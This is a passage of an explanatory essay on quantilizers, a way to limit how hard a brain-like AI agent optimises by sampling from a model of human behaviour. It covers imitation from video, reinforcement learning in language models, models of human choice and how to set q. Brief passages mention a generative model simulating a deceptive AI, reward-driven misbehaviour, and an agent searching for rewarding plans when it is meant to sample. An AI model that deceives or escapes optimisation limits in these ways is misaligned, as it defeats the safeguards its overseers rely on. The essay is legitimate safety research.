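The programmers still have to supply the rule. Knowing that one passer-by in five joins the line does not make an observer join it one time in five. The agent's code would have to use the forecast about Ahmed as the probability of the agent's own action, which requires distinguishing "I will do X" from "Bob is doing X" in the world model and swapping them. Byrnes hoped that interpretability tools might make this possible even if nobody could tell what X was, but he had no particularly strong reason to think they would. He also noticed that small children often want to do whatever they see an older child doing, so human social instincts may contain a mechanism that makes this swap, though nobody has identified it.

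Putting the agent in a person's place also changes the situation. The man expects a nurse to walk into his bedroom at night, but a machine that does the same thing may terrify him. So the designers need a forecast of what a person would do in the agent's position, for instance while operating it by remote control. The world model will have had few examples of this to learn from unless people operate the agent.

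### Bodies, speeds and tools

A caregiver uses two hands and two legs to fetch a blanket, but the agent might have wheels and a single gripper, or be a program with no body. It could try to copy the caregiver's movements as closely as possible, but a close copy can be worse than no attempt. A robot that starts to lift a man out of his chair as a nurse would, and lacks the strength to finish, will drop him.

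The agent could instead copy the result. The human model would predict how the room will look once the caregiver has finished, and the agent would find its own way to achieve that. Robots can do simple versions of the second part. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the intended outcome, it could then control a robot arm in unfamiliar laboratories by searching for movements that its world model predicted would produce it.

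People show care in their methods as well as their aims, and copying only their results leaves out the care in their methods. The caregiver steps around the sleeping dog and doesn't pull the blanket off someone else's bed. If the human model supplies only the result, a man under a blanket, an optimizer chooses all the steps to get there. This is the sedative problem again, and a small change in q doesn't fix it.

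Speed is a separate difficulty. Sending a message is an ordinary human action, but a person might send 20 in an afternoon, while a program could send 20,000. If the quantilizer's bound allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious damage per message, the total risk over 20 messages is at most 0.2%. Over 20,000 messages, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Designers could hold the agent to a human pace, but they would lose one of the main advantages of using a machine.

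### Shared channels

All these difficulties are smaller if the agent acts through the same narrow channel as the people it predicts. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, suggested something similar to Byrnes in a discussion of his 2021 post. The AI could look at one place where human actions enter the system, such as a person's Facebook posts, instead of searching the world model for them.

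Byrnes worked through the case of someone typing at a computer. If the AI receives the keystrokes on a separate input line, each one automatically counts as a deliberate human action, so nobody has to search the world model for such actions. Supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) can then produce a probability for each possible next keystroke in any real or imagined situation. Byrnes was confident that a brain-like learning algorithm could do this. A second line would carry the person's reports of how well things were going, which the AI could also learn to predict. It would then quantilize over the predicted typing, using the predicted reports as the score. Byrnes called this "a nice end-to-end story", and his discussion comes closer than any other known text to describing quantilization with a brain-like agent's human model.

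The channel handles the translation into the first person, because the agent can type a predicted keystroke itself. It also removes the mismatch between bodies, since a keyboard works the same way whoever uses it. The agent could still do a lot for the elderly man, such as ordering a blanket, turning up an internet-connected thermostat or asking a neighbor to check on him. Unlike a separate typing predictor, it could use everything in its world model about the man and his house.

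One drawback of restricting the agent in this way is that it cannot carry the blanket upstairs. Kosoy also warned that someone could hijack the channel, so that the agent no longer receives what the person meant to type. Byrnes was more worried about the agent's ability. Keystrokes are the end product of thinking, and he believed that to come up with, say, a new way of framing a research problem, a system has to explore lines of thought it has never seen a person take. He expected the design to stop improving long before less safe ones did. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that a system that matches people and then selects among their likely actions should already do significantly better than they do.

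### Inferring actions from video

Most human actions leave no record of keystrokes, but a second model can sometimes infer them from their effects. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2022 with video pretraining, a method they used to teach a program to play the video game Minecraft.

1. Contractors played the game for about 2,000 hours while software recorded the screen, their key presses and their mouse movements.
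2. A network learned from these recordings to infer which keys and movements lay behind each change on the screen. It saw the frames both before and after the action, which makes the task much easier than guessing what a player will do next.
3. This network labeled about 70,000 hours of gameplay video from the internet with the actions it inferred.
4. Another network learned from the labeled video to predict a player's next action from earlier frames alone. Its predictions were in the form of key presses and mouse movements, so they could control the game directly.

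The resulting program could chop down trees and craft basic tools. After further training by reinforcement learning, it sometimes made a diamond pickaxe, which takes a practiced player more than 20 minutes.

A brain-like agent could follow the same steps without hiring contractors, because it knows its own motor commands and sees what they do. A child learning to talk can similarly learn which tongue movements make which sounds. The agent would learn from its own practice to infer commands from their effects, then apply this skill to the people it watches. The task was unusually simple in Minecraft, though, because the program had the same controls as the players and the videos showed the game from the player's own viewpoint. The program therefore didn't have to account for a different body or viewpoint.

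Later work tries to learn from data that mostly lacks recorded actions. One network compresses the difference between two successive frames into a short code, called a latent action, and another reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the code. Because the code is short, it should keep only what can't be predicted from the earlier frame, which in a simple scene is mainly the action. Researchers then use a small set of recordings with known commands to connect the codes to real movements.

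Many of the changes in everyday video are not anyone's deliberate action, such as a curtain moving or a passer-by crossing the background, and the code captures these too. In 2025, Alexander Nikulin and colleagues tested a leading method of this type in simulated scenes with distracting backgrounds and found that it did badly. When they supplied the true actions for as little as 2.5% of the data during this stage, later performance improved about fourfold on average. This suggests that a brain-like agent would be hard to build this way without some recordings of known actions.

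Transfer from human bodies to robot bodies has also begun to work. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that videos of people helped its robots only after the robots' model had trained on many different scenes, tasks and robot bodies. The videos then nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings. According to the company, varied training leads the model to represent human and robot movements in similar ways. A brain-like agent with broad experience might develop the same kind of representation, but this is a conjecture.

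These projects judged their methods mainly by whether the system could do the task. A quantilizer also needs accurate estimates of how often people take each action, including rare harmful ones. Suppose people take some harmful action once in a million times, and the inferring network misclassifies harmless actions as this one once in ten thousand times. The base distribution would then make the harmful action about a hundred times too common, and selection could multiply that error again.

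### Why not use a separate imitator?

If the agent's own human model needs so much conversion, designers could use a language model as the base distribution instead. The language model would propose courses of action in words, and the brain-like agent would rank and sample them. For physical work, people could operate the robot by remote control while software recorded their commands. An imitator trained on those recordings would produce actions in the robot's own format, though each hour of data would take a person an hour to record.

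The agent's own human model would probably have two advantages over a language model. It would cover whatever the agent can observe, including how this particular man likes his tea, and would keep learning after the language model's training had ended. It might also understand situations that a language model does not. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) still held in December 2026 that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. If he is right, a language model could be predicting what people would do in situations it had misunderstood. This objection is limited, though, because the base distribution only has to be mostly harmless and occasionally good, not as capable as the agent.

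A dedicated imitator has the advantage of modeling people in more detail than an agent with its own goals, which models them only as finely as those goals require. An agent running a shop has to predict how many customers will buy umbrellas, but has little use for predicting how each would word a complaint. An imitator has to predict the wording too. This detail helps a quantilizer wherever it separates harmful actions from harmless ones that resemble them, though skeptics of imitation consider it wasteful because much of the effort goes into reproducing human quirks and errors.

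Byrnes raised a more basic objection. He argued that anyone who could imitate people well enough would have better uses for the imitation than quantilizing it. He had in mind an AGI that would reach the same conclusions as a particular trustworthy person for the same reasons, and would share the social instincts behind that person's morality. Otherwise, he argued, it would stop resembling the person as soon as it met anything unfamiliar. The designers could let such an AGI run, so that it went on learning as the person would with more time to read and think. They might also enlarge its working memory. Byrnes told Kosoy that at this point one could drop the quantilizer and rely on the AGI's close resemblance to a human being.

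This objection is convincing only for imitation that deep, and Byrnes was unsure how to achieve it. A person's actions reveal little about the train of thought behind them. He suggested recording brain activity, which he doubted would help much, and building the AGI on the same kind of algorithm as the brain, which he thought more promising. A quantilizer can use much shallower imitation, because it needs only the probabilities of actions in the situations it meets. It also has a numerical limit on expected harm, which an enhanced copy of a trustworthy person would lack.

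### Reinforcement learning in language models

Byrnes's contrast between language models that imitate and brain-like agents that pursue reward was easier to draw a few years ago. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks such as math problems and a program checks the answers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described this as the major new stage of training that emerged in 2025. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* repeats an older comparison of AI training to a cake, in which learning to predict data is the bulk and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. It adds that reinforcement learning may no longer take only a small share of the computing power used to train models that work as agents.

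Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, mentions a guess that reinforcement learning takes 20% of training compute and allows that the true figure could be above half, but argues that it accounts for a far smaller share of what the model learns. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a long attempt at a math problem may yield only a pass or a fail. By his estimate, reinforcement learning could use half the compute and supply just 0.01% of the information. In his invented example, pretraining raises the chance of completing a task from practically nothing to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. If progress is measured in doublings of that chance, pretraining accounts for about 322 and reinforcement learning for 10.

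Ten doublings matter a great deal for a quantilizer, because its limit on hidden harm depends on how many times more likely an outcome becomes, whatever share of the learning that change represents. Going from 0.1% to 90% makes an outcome 900 times as likely, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 never makes an outcome more than 100 times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling unless developers impose one, so it could make some harmful outputs thousands of times as common as they are in human text. Designers who use a language model as the base distribution should therefore prefer one that has had little or no reinforcement learning, and leave the selecting to the quantilizer. Even that model is an imperfect record of human conduct, since its training text includes fiction and raw data.

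Selecting among a model's outputs can recover some of what reinforcement learning adds. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* describes a 2025 experiment in which Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. When the trained model could solve a problem, the original could generally solve it too within about a thousand attempts. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 could therefore find most of the same solutions, and its bound on hidden cost would still apply. This method works only if correct answers score higher than incorrect ones.

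Long tasks are the main exception. If a solution takes 20 steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 10²⁰ attempts, too rarely for any practical amount of sampling to find a success. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 36% of attempts. Byrnes suspects this explains why another 2025 paper, by Liu and colleagues, found problems that only the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve. He also warns that all this research used open models that are now out of date.

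Some readers objected that the amount of information isn't what matters, since recording which pastry each bakery is known for takes a lot of it, while changing a model's goals may take very little. Byrnes called this a reasonable position but replied that goals also come partly from pretraining. A model trained only on human text will continue "I'm cold" with something about putting on a coat, and once it can use tools, that habit can turn into action. He concedes that even the comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning so far has caused obvious misbehavior of the kind he expects from reward-driven agents. His contrast therefore explains where language models get their abilities better than it justifies treating the latest ones as stand-ins for people.

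## Which people should it predict, and how far could it surpass them?

The agent should predict a broad group of people who attempt the same kind of task and whose conduct the designers have reason to trust. Predicting just one person can leave the agent too few actions to choose from, and predicting people of extraordinary ability means describing conduct that nobody has observed. With a suitable group, the agent can do reliably what people manage only occasionally. How much further it can safely go depends on how much more common success is than serious harm in that group.

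### When the prediction is too good

Suppose the human model has detailed information about one caregiver's habits, the room and what the man has just said, and predicts with 99% confidence that she will fetch a blanket. A quantilizer then has almost nothing to select from. Her other possible actions have a total probability of 0.01, so with q = 0.1 the agent does something else at most 10% of the time. If the designers set q below 0.01, the agent may never fetch the blanket, but it will then be choosing among actions this caregiver hardly ever takes.

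A less accurate model offers more variety, but the added variety comes from the model's uncertainty and not from her behavior, so her good record is no reason to trust it. For example, if the model hasn't learned whether she ever gives sedatives, it might assign sedation a probability of 2%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could then sedate the man 20% of the time.

### How well models predict human choices

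The difficulty is serious only if people are that predictable. The best-known attempt to predict them across many tasks is Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made it by further training the language model Llama on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested it on people whose choices it had not seen. Its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what a person actually chose, was 0.44. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. Specialized psychological models averaged 0.56 (57%), and Llama without the further training averaged 0.58 (56%).

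Bigger models may not do much better. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models of different sizes on the same data. The eight they compared most closely all gave the actual choice a typical probability of 58% to 60% on a subset of the tasks, and a model with less than 1% of Centaur's parameters could match Centaur's performance. This looks like a ceiling set by randomness in people's choices, though Oh and Gobet allow that the training method may set it instead. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a game where people chose between two options. Flexible neural networks found structure that a simpler model had missed, but people's choices were still harder to predict when they had six turns to explore than when they had one. The paper notes that this does not prove the remaining variation is random.

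Knowing about the individual improves predictions a little. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each of whom did several different tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behavior in another. When the two tasks were of different types, the model typically assigned a probability of 49% to the actual choice for decisions about risk and delay, compared with 45% for Centaur, and 31% for social decisions, compared with 30%.

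These figures are far below 99%, so a quantilizer would have plenty to select from in such experiments. But psychologists favor tasks on which people differ, and a caregiver's response to "I'm cold" may be much more predictable. A brain-like AGI might also predict people far better than Centaur does. Even so, long plans would still vary. If the model predicts each of 50 successive choices with 90% confidence, the most likely sequence has a probability of only about 0.5%, although many of the alternatives would differ from it only trivially.

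A quantilizer also has to generate behavior, which is harder than predicting it. When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, it sees everything the person has done so far. When it generates a whole sequence, it sees only its own earlier choices, so its mistakes can build up. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on a game in which one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the odds swapped halfway through. People switch after several turns without a reward. Centaur shifted only weakly toward the better option, and in some runs it kept choosing the old one to the end. A model that simply repeats a player's last choice also predicts most turns correctly, and it also fails to switch when it plays on its own.

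Binz and colleagues had got better results from their own simulations. Centaur averaged 54.1 points in the exploration game, compared with 52.8 for people, and in another experiment it reproduced the mixture of strategies found in the population rather than one average strategy. Namazova and colleagues examined the exploration game turn by turn and found that Centaur did not shift from exploring to exploiting as people do. A base distribution can therefore have roughly the right averages while its individual sequences are unlike anything a person would do.

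Researchers also dispute what Centaur's predictions are based on. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with a command to always press J. A model that followed instructions would have chosen J every time, but Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialized models did. Oh and Gobet then tested their own models on 27 experiments. Removing the instructions again made little difference, but hiding what people saw and the results of their choices made the predictions worse than chance. So these models do use the details of a task, but they may give too little weight to a description of it. This matters for a quantilizer because its designers would have to describe an unusual situation to the model, such as a person operating a robot.

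Accuracy also falls on unfamiliar tasks. On eighteen experiments unlike those in the training data, Oh and Gobet's eight models gave the choice people actually made a typical probability of only 36% to 45%. Centaur gave it 19% on logic problems, a type of task it had not trained on. An agent's human model is least reliable where people have left few examples, which is also where the agent is most useful.

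*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant consistently makes its behavior less like people's. This is another reason to use a raw model if the base distribution comes from a language model. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data come mostly from Western, educated and relatively rich populations, so the data mostly show how those people behave.

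### Three ways to widen the prediction

If the agent does come to predict individuals almost perfectly, designers can restore variety in several ways. Each changes what the guarantee means.

The simplest option is to predict a group. The human model forecasts what each of a thousand caregivers would do and averages the forecasts. Hidden cost is then at most 1/q times that of the average member, so one careful caregiver's record is no longer enough to show that it will be low. Selection can also favor the worst members of the group. If one caregiver in a thousand routinely sedates people to keep them quiet, and sedation scores well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could imitate that caregiver 10% of the time.

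Designers could instead keep a single caregiver and describe her situation more coarsely. The description might include only that a man is cold on a winter evening, and the human model would then average over what she might do in all the situations that fit. This is risky if the missing details affect safety. She may give hot milk to most of the people she looks after but never to one who is allergic to it. Her record shows no harm from milk because she knows about the allergy. If the description omits it, the agent may give the allergic man milk, and her record puts no limit on the harm. A more cautious version changes only details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of a list of options or a word she has just thought of. The reasoning is that people miss many good plans only because they don't think of them. Even small changes can matter, though. If the description makes the room slightly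 warmer, that could change whether it is sensible to decide he needs a coat.

People could also randomize on purpose. For example, a caregiver could list 100 plans she considers acceptable and roll dice to choose one. This gives the clearest guarantee, because the designers know every probability exactly and she has checked every plan. But it takes a lot of her time, and the agent can never go beyond her list. With q = 0.01, the agent would take the highest-scoring plan, so its safety would depend on her having checked all 100 properly.

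### Conditioning on a good and capable person

Designers could narrow the group by using the human model to predict what a good and capable person would do when attempting the task. This is called conditioning, which means keeping only the cases with a certain property and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. If a fraction r of people have the property, conditioning can make an action at most 1/r times as likely as before, by the same arithmetic that lets a quantilizer make an action at most 1/q times as likely.

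If the human model predicts the most capable person in a thousand and the quantilizer uses q = 0.01, the factors of 1,000 and 100 multiply, so an action could become 100,000 times as common as it is among people in general. Ordinary people's low rate of harm then guarantees very little. The factor of 1,000 disappears if the designers know the smaller group's own rate of harm. Nurses, for example, are a small part of the population, but they have a track record, so the expected hidden harm from a quantilizer based on them is at most 100 times that from a nurse. There is no such record for the most capable caregiver who could ever live.

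Adam Jermyn examined this problem in a 2022 post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data, as a language model does with text. Jermyn proposed telling one that a good person wants to accomplish some task, then having it write that person's description of how they will do it. The model might write as someone who only believes they are good, since that also fits the prompt. Even if the prompt works, the result is only as capable as an ordinary good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry.

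Adding "extremely capable" to the prompt raises the output to the best human level but also increases the risk. The model might simulate a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. Lowering q increases both capability and risk further. The model may then simulate a biologist more brilliant than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying generative model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that the modest gain probably didn't justify drawing many samples.

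A reader replied that quantilizers should instead be compared with agents that don't use a generative model at all. Quantilizers are meant to be safer than those agents when the training data really are safe and the task needs little selection. The reader also thought that unsafe training data was a bigger problem than the trade-off Jermyn described. The first point is a good answer for a brain-like agent, which would otherwise search for the plan with the highest value. Jermyn's argument is still a reason to use no more selection than the task needs.

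According to another comment, the guarantee disappears unless there is an upper limit on the hidden cost of every action. Taylor's theorem requires only that the average cost of people's actions be finite, but that average is hard to estimate from any record if it depends on extremely rare and costly actions. Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist.

A third suggestion was to train the generative model on data that include rewards, such as scores in a game, and ask it for behavior in the top 5%. That is a quantilizer with q = 0.05. The model could then train on its own best output, so that its top 5% would gradually improve without anyone asking for genius-level performance. Jermyn did not find this very reassuring, because a series of small steps could still lead from an average person to a dangerous system. He has reason to worry, since each round can make an action 20 times as common,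 and three rounds can make it 8,000 times as common as it was among people.

### The limit on performance

Let p be the probability that a person succeeds at a task, and suppose every success scores higher than every failure. If p is at least q, everything the quantilizer keeps is a success. If p is smaller than q, the agent keeps all the successes, and they make up a fraction p/q of what it keeps. Its chance of success is therefore

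min(1, p/q).

No other rule that makes actions at most 1/q times as common can do better. If a person attempting the task does serious harm with probability h, the agent does so with probability at most h/q. Lowering q raises the chance of success and this limit on harm by the same factor until success is certain, after which it can only add risk. The result therefore depends on how much more common success is than harm among people, as the following invented figures show.

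| Task | People succeed (p) | People do harm (h) | q | Agent succeeds | Agent does harm, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm the man within an hour | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | Always | 1 in 5,000 |
| Cure his rare disease | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Cure his rare disease | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | Always | No limit |
| Prove a difficult theorem | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | Always | 1 in 1,000 |

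Warming the man is easy, and a little selection makes the agent completely reliable at it. People who attempt the cure cause harm 100 times as often as they succeed. If the designers accept a 1% risk, the agent will almost always fail, and if they insist on success, the guarantee no longer limits the risk. The theorem is just as hard for people as the cure, but attempts to prove theorems seldom hurt anyone, so the agent can select ten thousand times more strongly than it can for the cure.

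The table also assumes that no failed attempt scores as high as a success. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 at the cure looks successful but isn't. These false successes then outnumber the real ones by 100 to 1. If both get the same score, the agent has about a 1% chance of picking a real cure, however small q is. This problem doesn't arise for theorems either, because a computer can check a proof.

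Jeremy Gillen, in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, suggests thinking of a quantilizer with q = 0.001 as roughly as intelligent as a one-in-a-thousand person, but warns against trusting the comparison too far. The quantilizer selects among attempts rather than people, so the result may be what an average person does on their best day. An agent that performed at its best every day would be more reliable than anyone it learned from. But it can't produce a plan that its human model assigns zero probability.

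### Choosing q

*Embedded Agency* uses the bound on hidden cost to set q equal to the average hidden cost of people's actions divided by the expected cost the designers will accept. The survey does not explain how to estimate that average or choose the acceptable cost.

Whether a good value of q exists depends on how an action's score relates to the harm the score doesn't measure. One exists, for example, when most actions are harmless and mediocre, fewer are harmless and good, and a very small number score highest but do great damage. The agent then picks mostly mediocre actions if q is too large, and only damaging ones if q is too small. If only damaging actions score well, no value of q is useful, and the designers need a better score.

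Keeping every action that scores within 10% of the best, however rare, would remove the mediocre ones. But it would make the other error more likely, and it would give up the fixed limit of 1/q, because people may take such high-scoring actions extremely rarely. A more promising approach is to make safe, successful actions common. The designers could put blankets and a hot-water bottle within easy reach and stop the score from rising once the man is warm enough. Many ordinary plans would then get the maximum score, and a large q would be enough.

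Trial and error is a poor way to choose q. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose one human plan in a million is disastrous and also has the highest score. The designers start at q = 0.01 and divide q by ten after every 20 trials without a disaster. They have about an 80% chance of seeing no disaster from the first trial through the last one at q = 0.0001. At the next setting, q = 0.00001, each trial has a one in ten chance of disaster.

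Gillen tries to calculate q from what designers know about the errors in the score. The agent has a probability distribution φ over the true value V of each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. Designers compare φ with the true values of a sample of human actions and derive a limit B on its average error:

E_D[−log φ(V)] ≤ B.

The error is large when φ gave the true value a low probability. Selection can increase it, but only by the usual factor:

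E_Q[−log φ(V)] + C ≤ (B + C)/q,

where C is a constant large enough to keep the error from counting as negative. The agent considers every set of true values that satisfies this second limit and chooses the distribution over actions with the best worst case. Nobody has to pick q by hand, because it follows from the solution. The better the designers' knowledge of the score's errors, the more selection the agent applies. The solution is often an ordinary quantilizer, but it sometimes also discards the very highest-scoring actions, where the estimates are least reliable.

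Gillen acknowledges that the method needs very accurate knowledge of value before it allows much selection. For example, if people check 1,000 human actions and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of such actions are harmful. With q = 0.01, the agent's chance of harm could still be 30%. To bring that down to 1%, they would have to check about 30,000 actions and find none harmful. They can also check only outcomes they are able to judge, and the calculation gives almost no information about situations that never occur in the sample.

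One reader of Gillen's post pointed out that people will always be tempted to let an agent optimize slightly more, since each small step seems to do little damage. Gillen hopes that people will be less inclined to change a calculated q than one that somebody chose, but concedes that his method limits capabilities and that developers will be tempted to bypass the limit.

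## How would sampling and selection run inside such an agent?

The agent would draw a batch of plans from its human model, score them with its value function and pick at random among the best. This takes about 1/q draws per decision, which is practical unless q is very small. Keeping reward from influencing the draws is harder, because in a brain-like agent the prospect of reward already affects which ideas arise. The agent also has to select among whole plans or policies, because small selections made one after another can multiply into a very large one.

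### The procedure

Suppose the designers have found the human model and can turn its predictions into actions for the agent. To keep the elderly man warm with q = 0.01, the agent would work as follows.

1. Describe the task and the situation. The man says he is cold, it is evening, and the agent can move around the house, use the phone and control the heating.
2. Draw 1,000 candidate plans from the human model. Each is one complete prediction of what a caregiver operating the agent would do.
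3. Score every plan. The world model predicts the results, and the value function estimates how much reward they will bring.
4. Rank the plans and keep the best ten.
5. Pick one of the ten with a random number generator.
6. Carry out the plan as drawn. If it leaves out a detail, such as which cupboard to open first, take the detail from the human model too, without ranking the options.
7. Observe the result, correct the world model and start again with the next decision.

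Common plans will appear many times in the batch, and the agent has to keep the duplicates. If it removed them, a plan that one caregiver in a thousand uses would count as much as one that most use.

The limit on hidden cost holds for a finite batch as well as for an exact quantilizer. A batch of N draws contains on average N × D(a) copies of plan a. If the agent keeps k plans, each copy has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so the probability of choosing a is at most

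N × D(a)/k = D(a)/q, where q = k/N.

This argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from. They can be noisy or simply wrong, and the limit still holds.

For q = 0.01, the smallest possible batch is 1/q, or 100 plans, and the agent keeps only the best one, which is best-of-n sampling. A batch of 1,000 closes about nine-tenths of the small gap in average percentile between best-of-n and an exact quantilizer, so larger batches add little. If the agent already knows the threshold score, it can instead draw plans one at a time until one exceeds it. This takes 100 draws on average, though about one decision in 20 will need more than 300.

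If drawing and scoring one plan takes a tenth of a second, 100 plans take ten seconds. At q = one in a million, a single decision would require about a million plans and take about 28 hours. Running the draws in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

The amount of computation also depends on how many possible futures the agent imagines when scoring each plan, which could be one or hundreds. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) examines a similar trade-off for someone choosing between two actions by imagining how things might turn out. Suppose the better action's chance of being the right choice is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. A blind guess is then right 50% of the time, a choice based on one imagined outcome about 67%, and a choice based on unlimited imagined outcomes 75%. Imagining more outcomes also leaves less time for other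 decisions. When a right choice gains as much as a wrong one loses, imagining a single outcome per decision gives the best return over many decisions, as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as imagining an outcome.

A quantilizer might therefore manage with quick, rough scores, which would reduce its performance somewhat but wouldn't weaken the limit on hidden cost. That limit does depend on the draws coming from D.

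### Reward-shaped proposals

In a brain, sampling and selection probably would not be separate steps. In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Byrnes describes the basal ganglia as a store of reward predictions for patterns of activity in the frontal lobe, where plans form. The basal ganglia favor the patterns with higher predicted reward. In an agent built the same way, plans with high predicted reward would come up more often than people carry them out, even before the agent ranked them.

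This kind of bias can undo the quantilizer's protection. In the earlier caregiving table, one caregiver in a thousand sedates the man, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so 1% of the time. Suppose that when the agent proposes plans, it multiplies each plan's human frequency by about 2.7 for every point of the plan's score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Sedation then makes up 8% of the candidates, while fetching a blanket, which 75% of caregivers do, falls to 6%. The same quantilizer now sedates the man 83% of the time.

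More generally, if the bias makes some plans up to B times as common among the candidates as among people, the limit on hidden cost rises from 1/q to B/q times the human average. Here B is about 83. In a real agent, nobody would know B, and if the agent searched for rewarding plans when it was supposed to be sampling them, B might have no upper limit.

Experiments suggest that human ideas arise in this biased way. *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 3,972 US residents on how a few options come to mind out of thousands. In one, people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every dish they had thought of, including those they had rejected at once. They also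 rated how much they liked each dish in general and how well it suited the restrictions.

| Dishes, as rated by the 185 people in the analysis | Above the midpoint | Below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| All dishes that came to mind, by general liking | 66% | 13% |
| All dishes that came to mind, by fit with the restrictions | 49% | 33% |
| Dishes finally chosen, by fit with the restrictions | 85% | 3% |

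Morris and colleagues conclude that people bring options to mind using estimates of value stored from past experience, then choose among them using estimates worked out for the situation.

Stored value affected what came to mind even when it was irrelevant to the task. In another experiment, people learned from 132 paired choices that each month of the year was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Months worth more points still came to mind slightly more often. The fitted model implies that the odds for the 12-point month were about 1.4 times those for the 1-point month. The effect was much larger when Morris and colleagues asked people which meal they would most or least want someone to cook for them. When people searched for the worst meal, liked dishes came to mind over six times as often as disliked dishes did when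 they searched for the best. Part of this difference may arise because people know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike.

D is supposed to reflect how often people do something, so the findings on frequency are the most relevant to a quantilizer. When 105 people also rated how often they ate each dish, general liking predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly as frequency did. In a version of the months experiment that varied how often people had chosen a month without changing its value, frequency had no detectable effect. An agent whose ideas arose the same way would sample from something closer to its own preferences than to D.

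Other work suggests the same. *Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands* reports recordings from rats foraging where the chances of reward kept changing. Activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, represented alternative paths in proportion to their relative value. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, note that someone deciding what to do doesn't list every possible action, such as standing on their head. In their view, the options that come to mind are already evaluated to some extent.

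### How people's choices compare with quantilizing

People in these experiments typically reported considering two to four options. Picking the best of three candidates makes an option at most three times as likely to be chosen as it was to come to mind on any one draw, so human choice resembles a quantilizer with a very small batch. But the candidates come from a distribution already shaped by the person's own preferences, and people then take the best one rather than picking randomly among the good ones. As Morris and colleagues acknowledge, people may also keep thinking until something seems good enough, in which case no fixed number of draws limits the selection.

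A simulation by Morris and colleagues suggests why people consider so few options. A simulated person had 1,000 possible actions. Evaluating an action in the current situation took one unit of time, and carrying out the chosen action took 25. Unless stored values were a perfect guide, the person gained the most over time by considering between 2 and 12 options. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have to consider about 100, so choosing and acting would take three to five times as long. It also couldn't save time as the person does, by considering only options with high stored values, because that is the bias it has to avoid.

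One theory of the brain does include something like a base distribution. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) starts from the difficulty of planning a route through a maze, where the value of turning left now depends on the best turn at the next junction, which depends on the one after that. Its model simplifies the problem with a default policy, a standing set of probabilities for each action at each point. The model finds the policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from the default. In an example with two options that are equally likely by default, this policy chooses the better one 73% of the time.

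A single-layer neural network can do the calculation, which reuses a stored map of where the default policy tends to lead. The map doesn't depend on the current goal, so it stays useful when the goal changes. Piray and Daw tested the model on a decision tree seven levels deep, with two branches at each point and random costs along the way. Over 100 simulations, its average costs were close to the lowest possible.

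Designers could use a human model's predictions as the default policy in a brain-like agent of this type, so that the agent could plan each new task around what people would do. Nobody has proposed this as a safety measure, and the theory differs from quantilization in two ways. First, in nearly all of Piray and Daw's simulations, the default policy treats every available move as equally likely, so it doesn't predict what anyone would do. Second, the penalty for departing from the default is a KL divergence, which doesn't limit any single action to 1/q times its default probability. The near-optimal result on the decision tree shows that an agent under this penalty can still behave almost like a maximizer.

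### Separating the sampler from the scorer

To draw from D, the agent needs a sampler that reward cannot influence. Byrnes's design already trains the world model and the value function on separate errors, but the two mix when the agent thinks. A brain has no switch that turns it off, but programmers could copy the human model and run the copy without any input from the value function. They would have to meet several conditions:

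- The human model learns only from its errors in predicting people, and never from reward.
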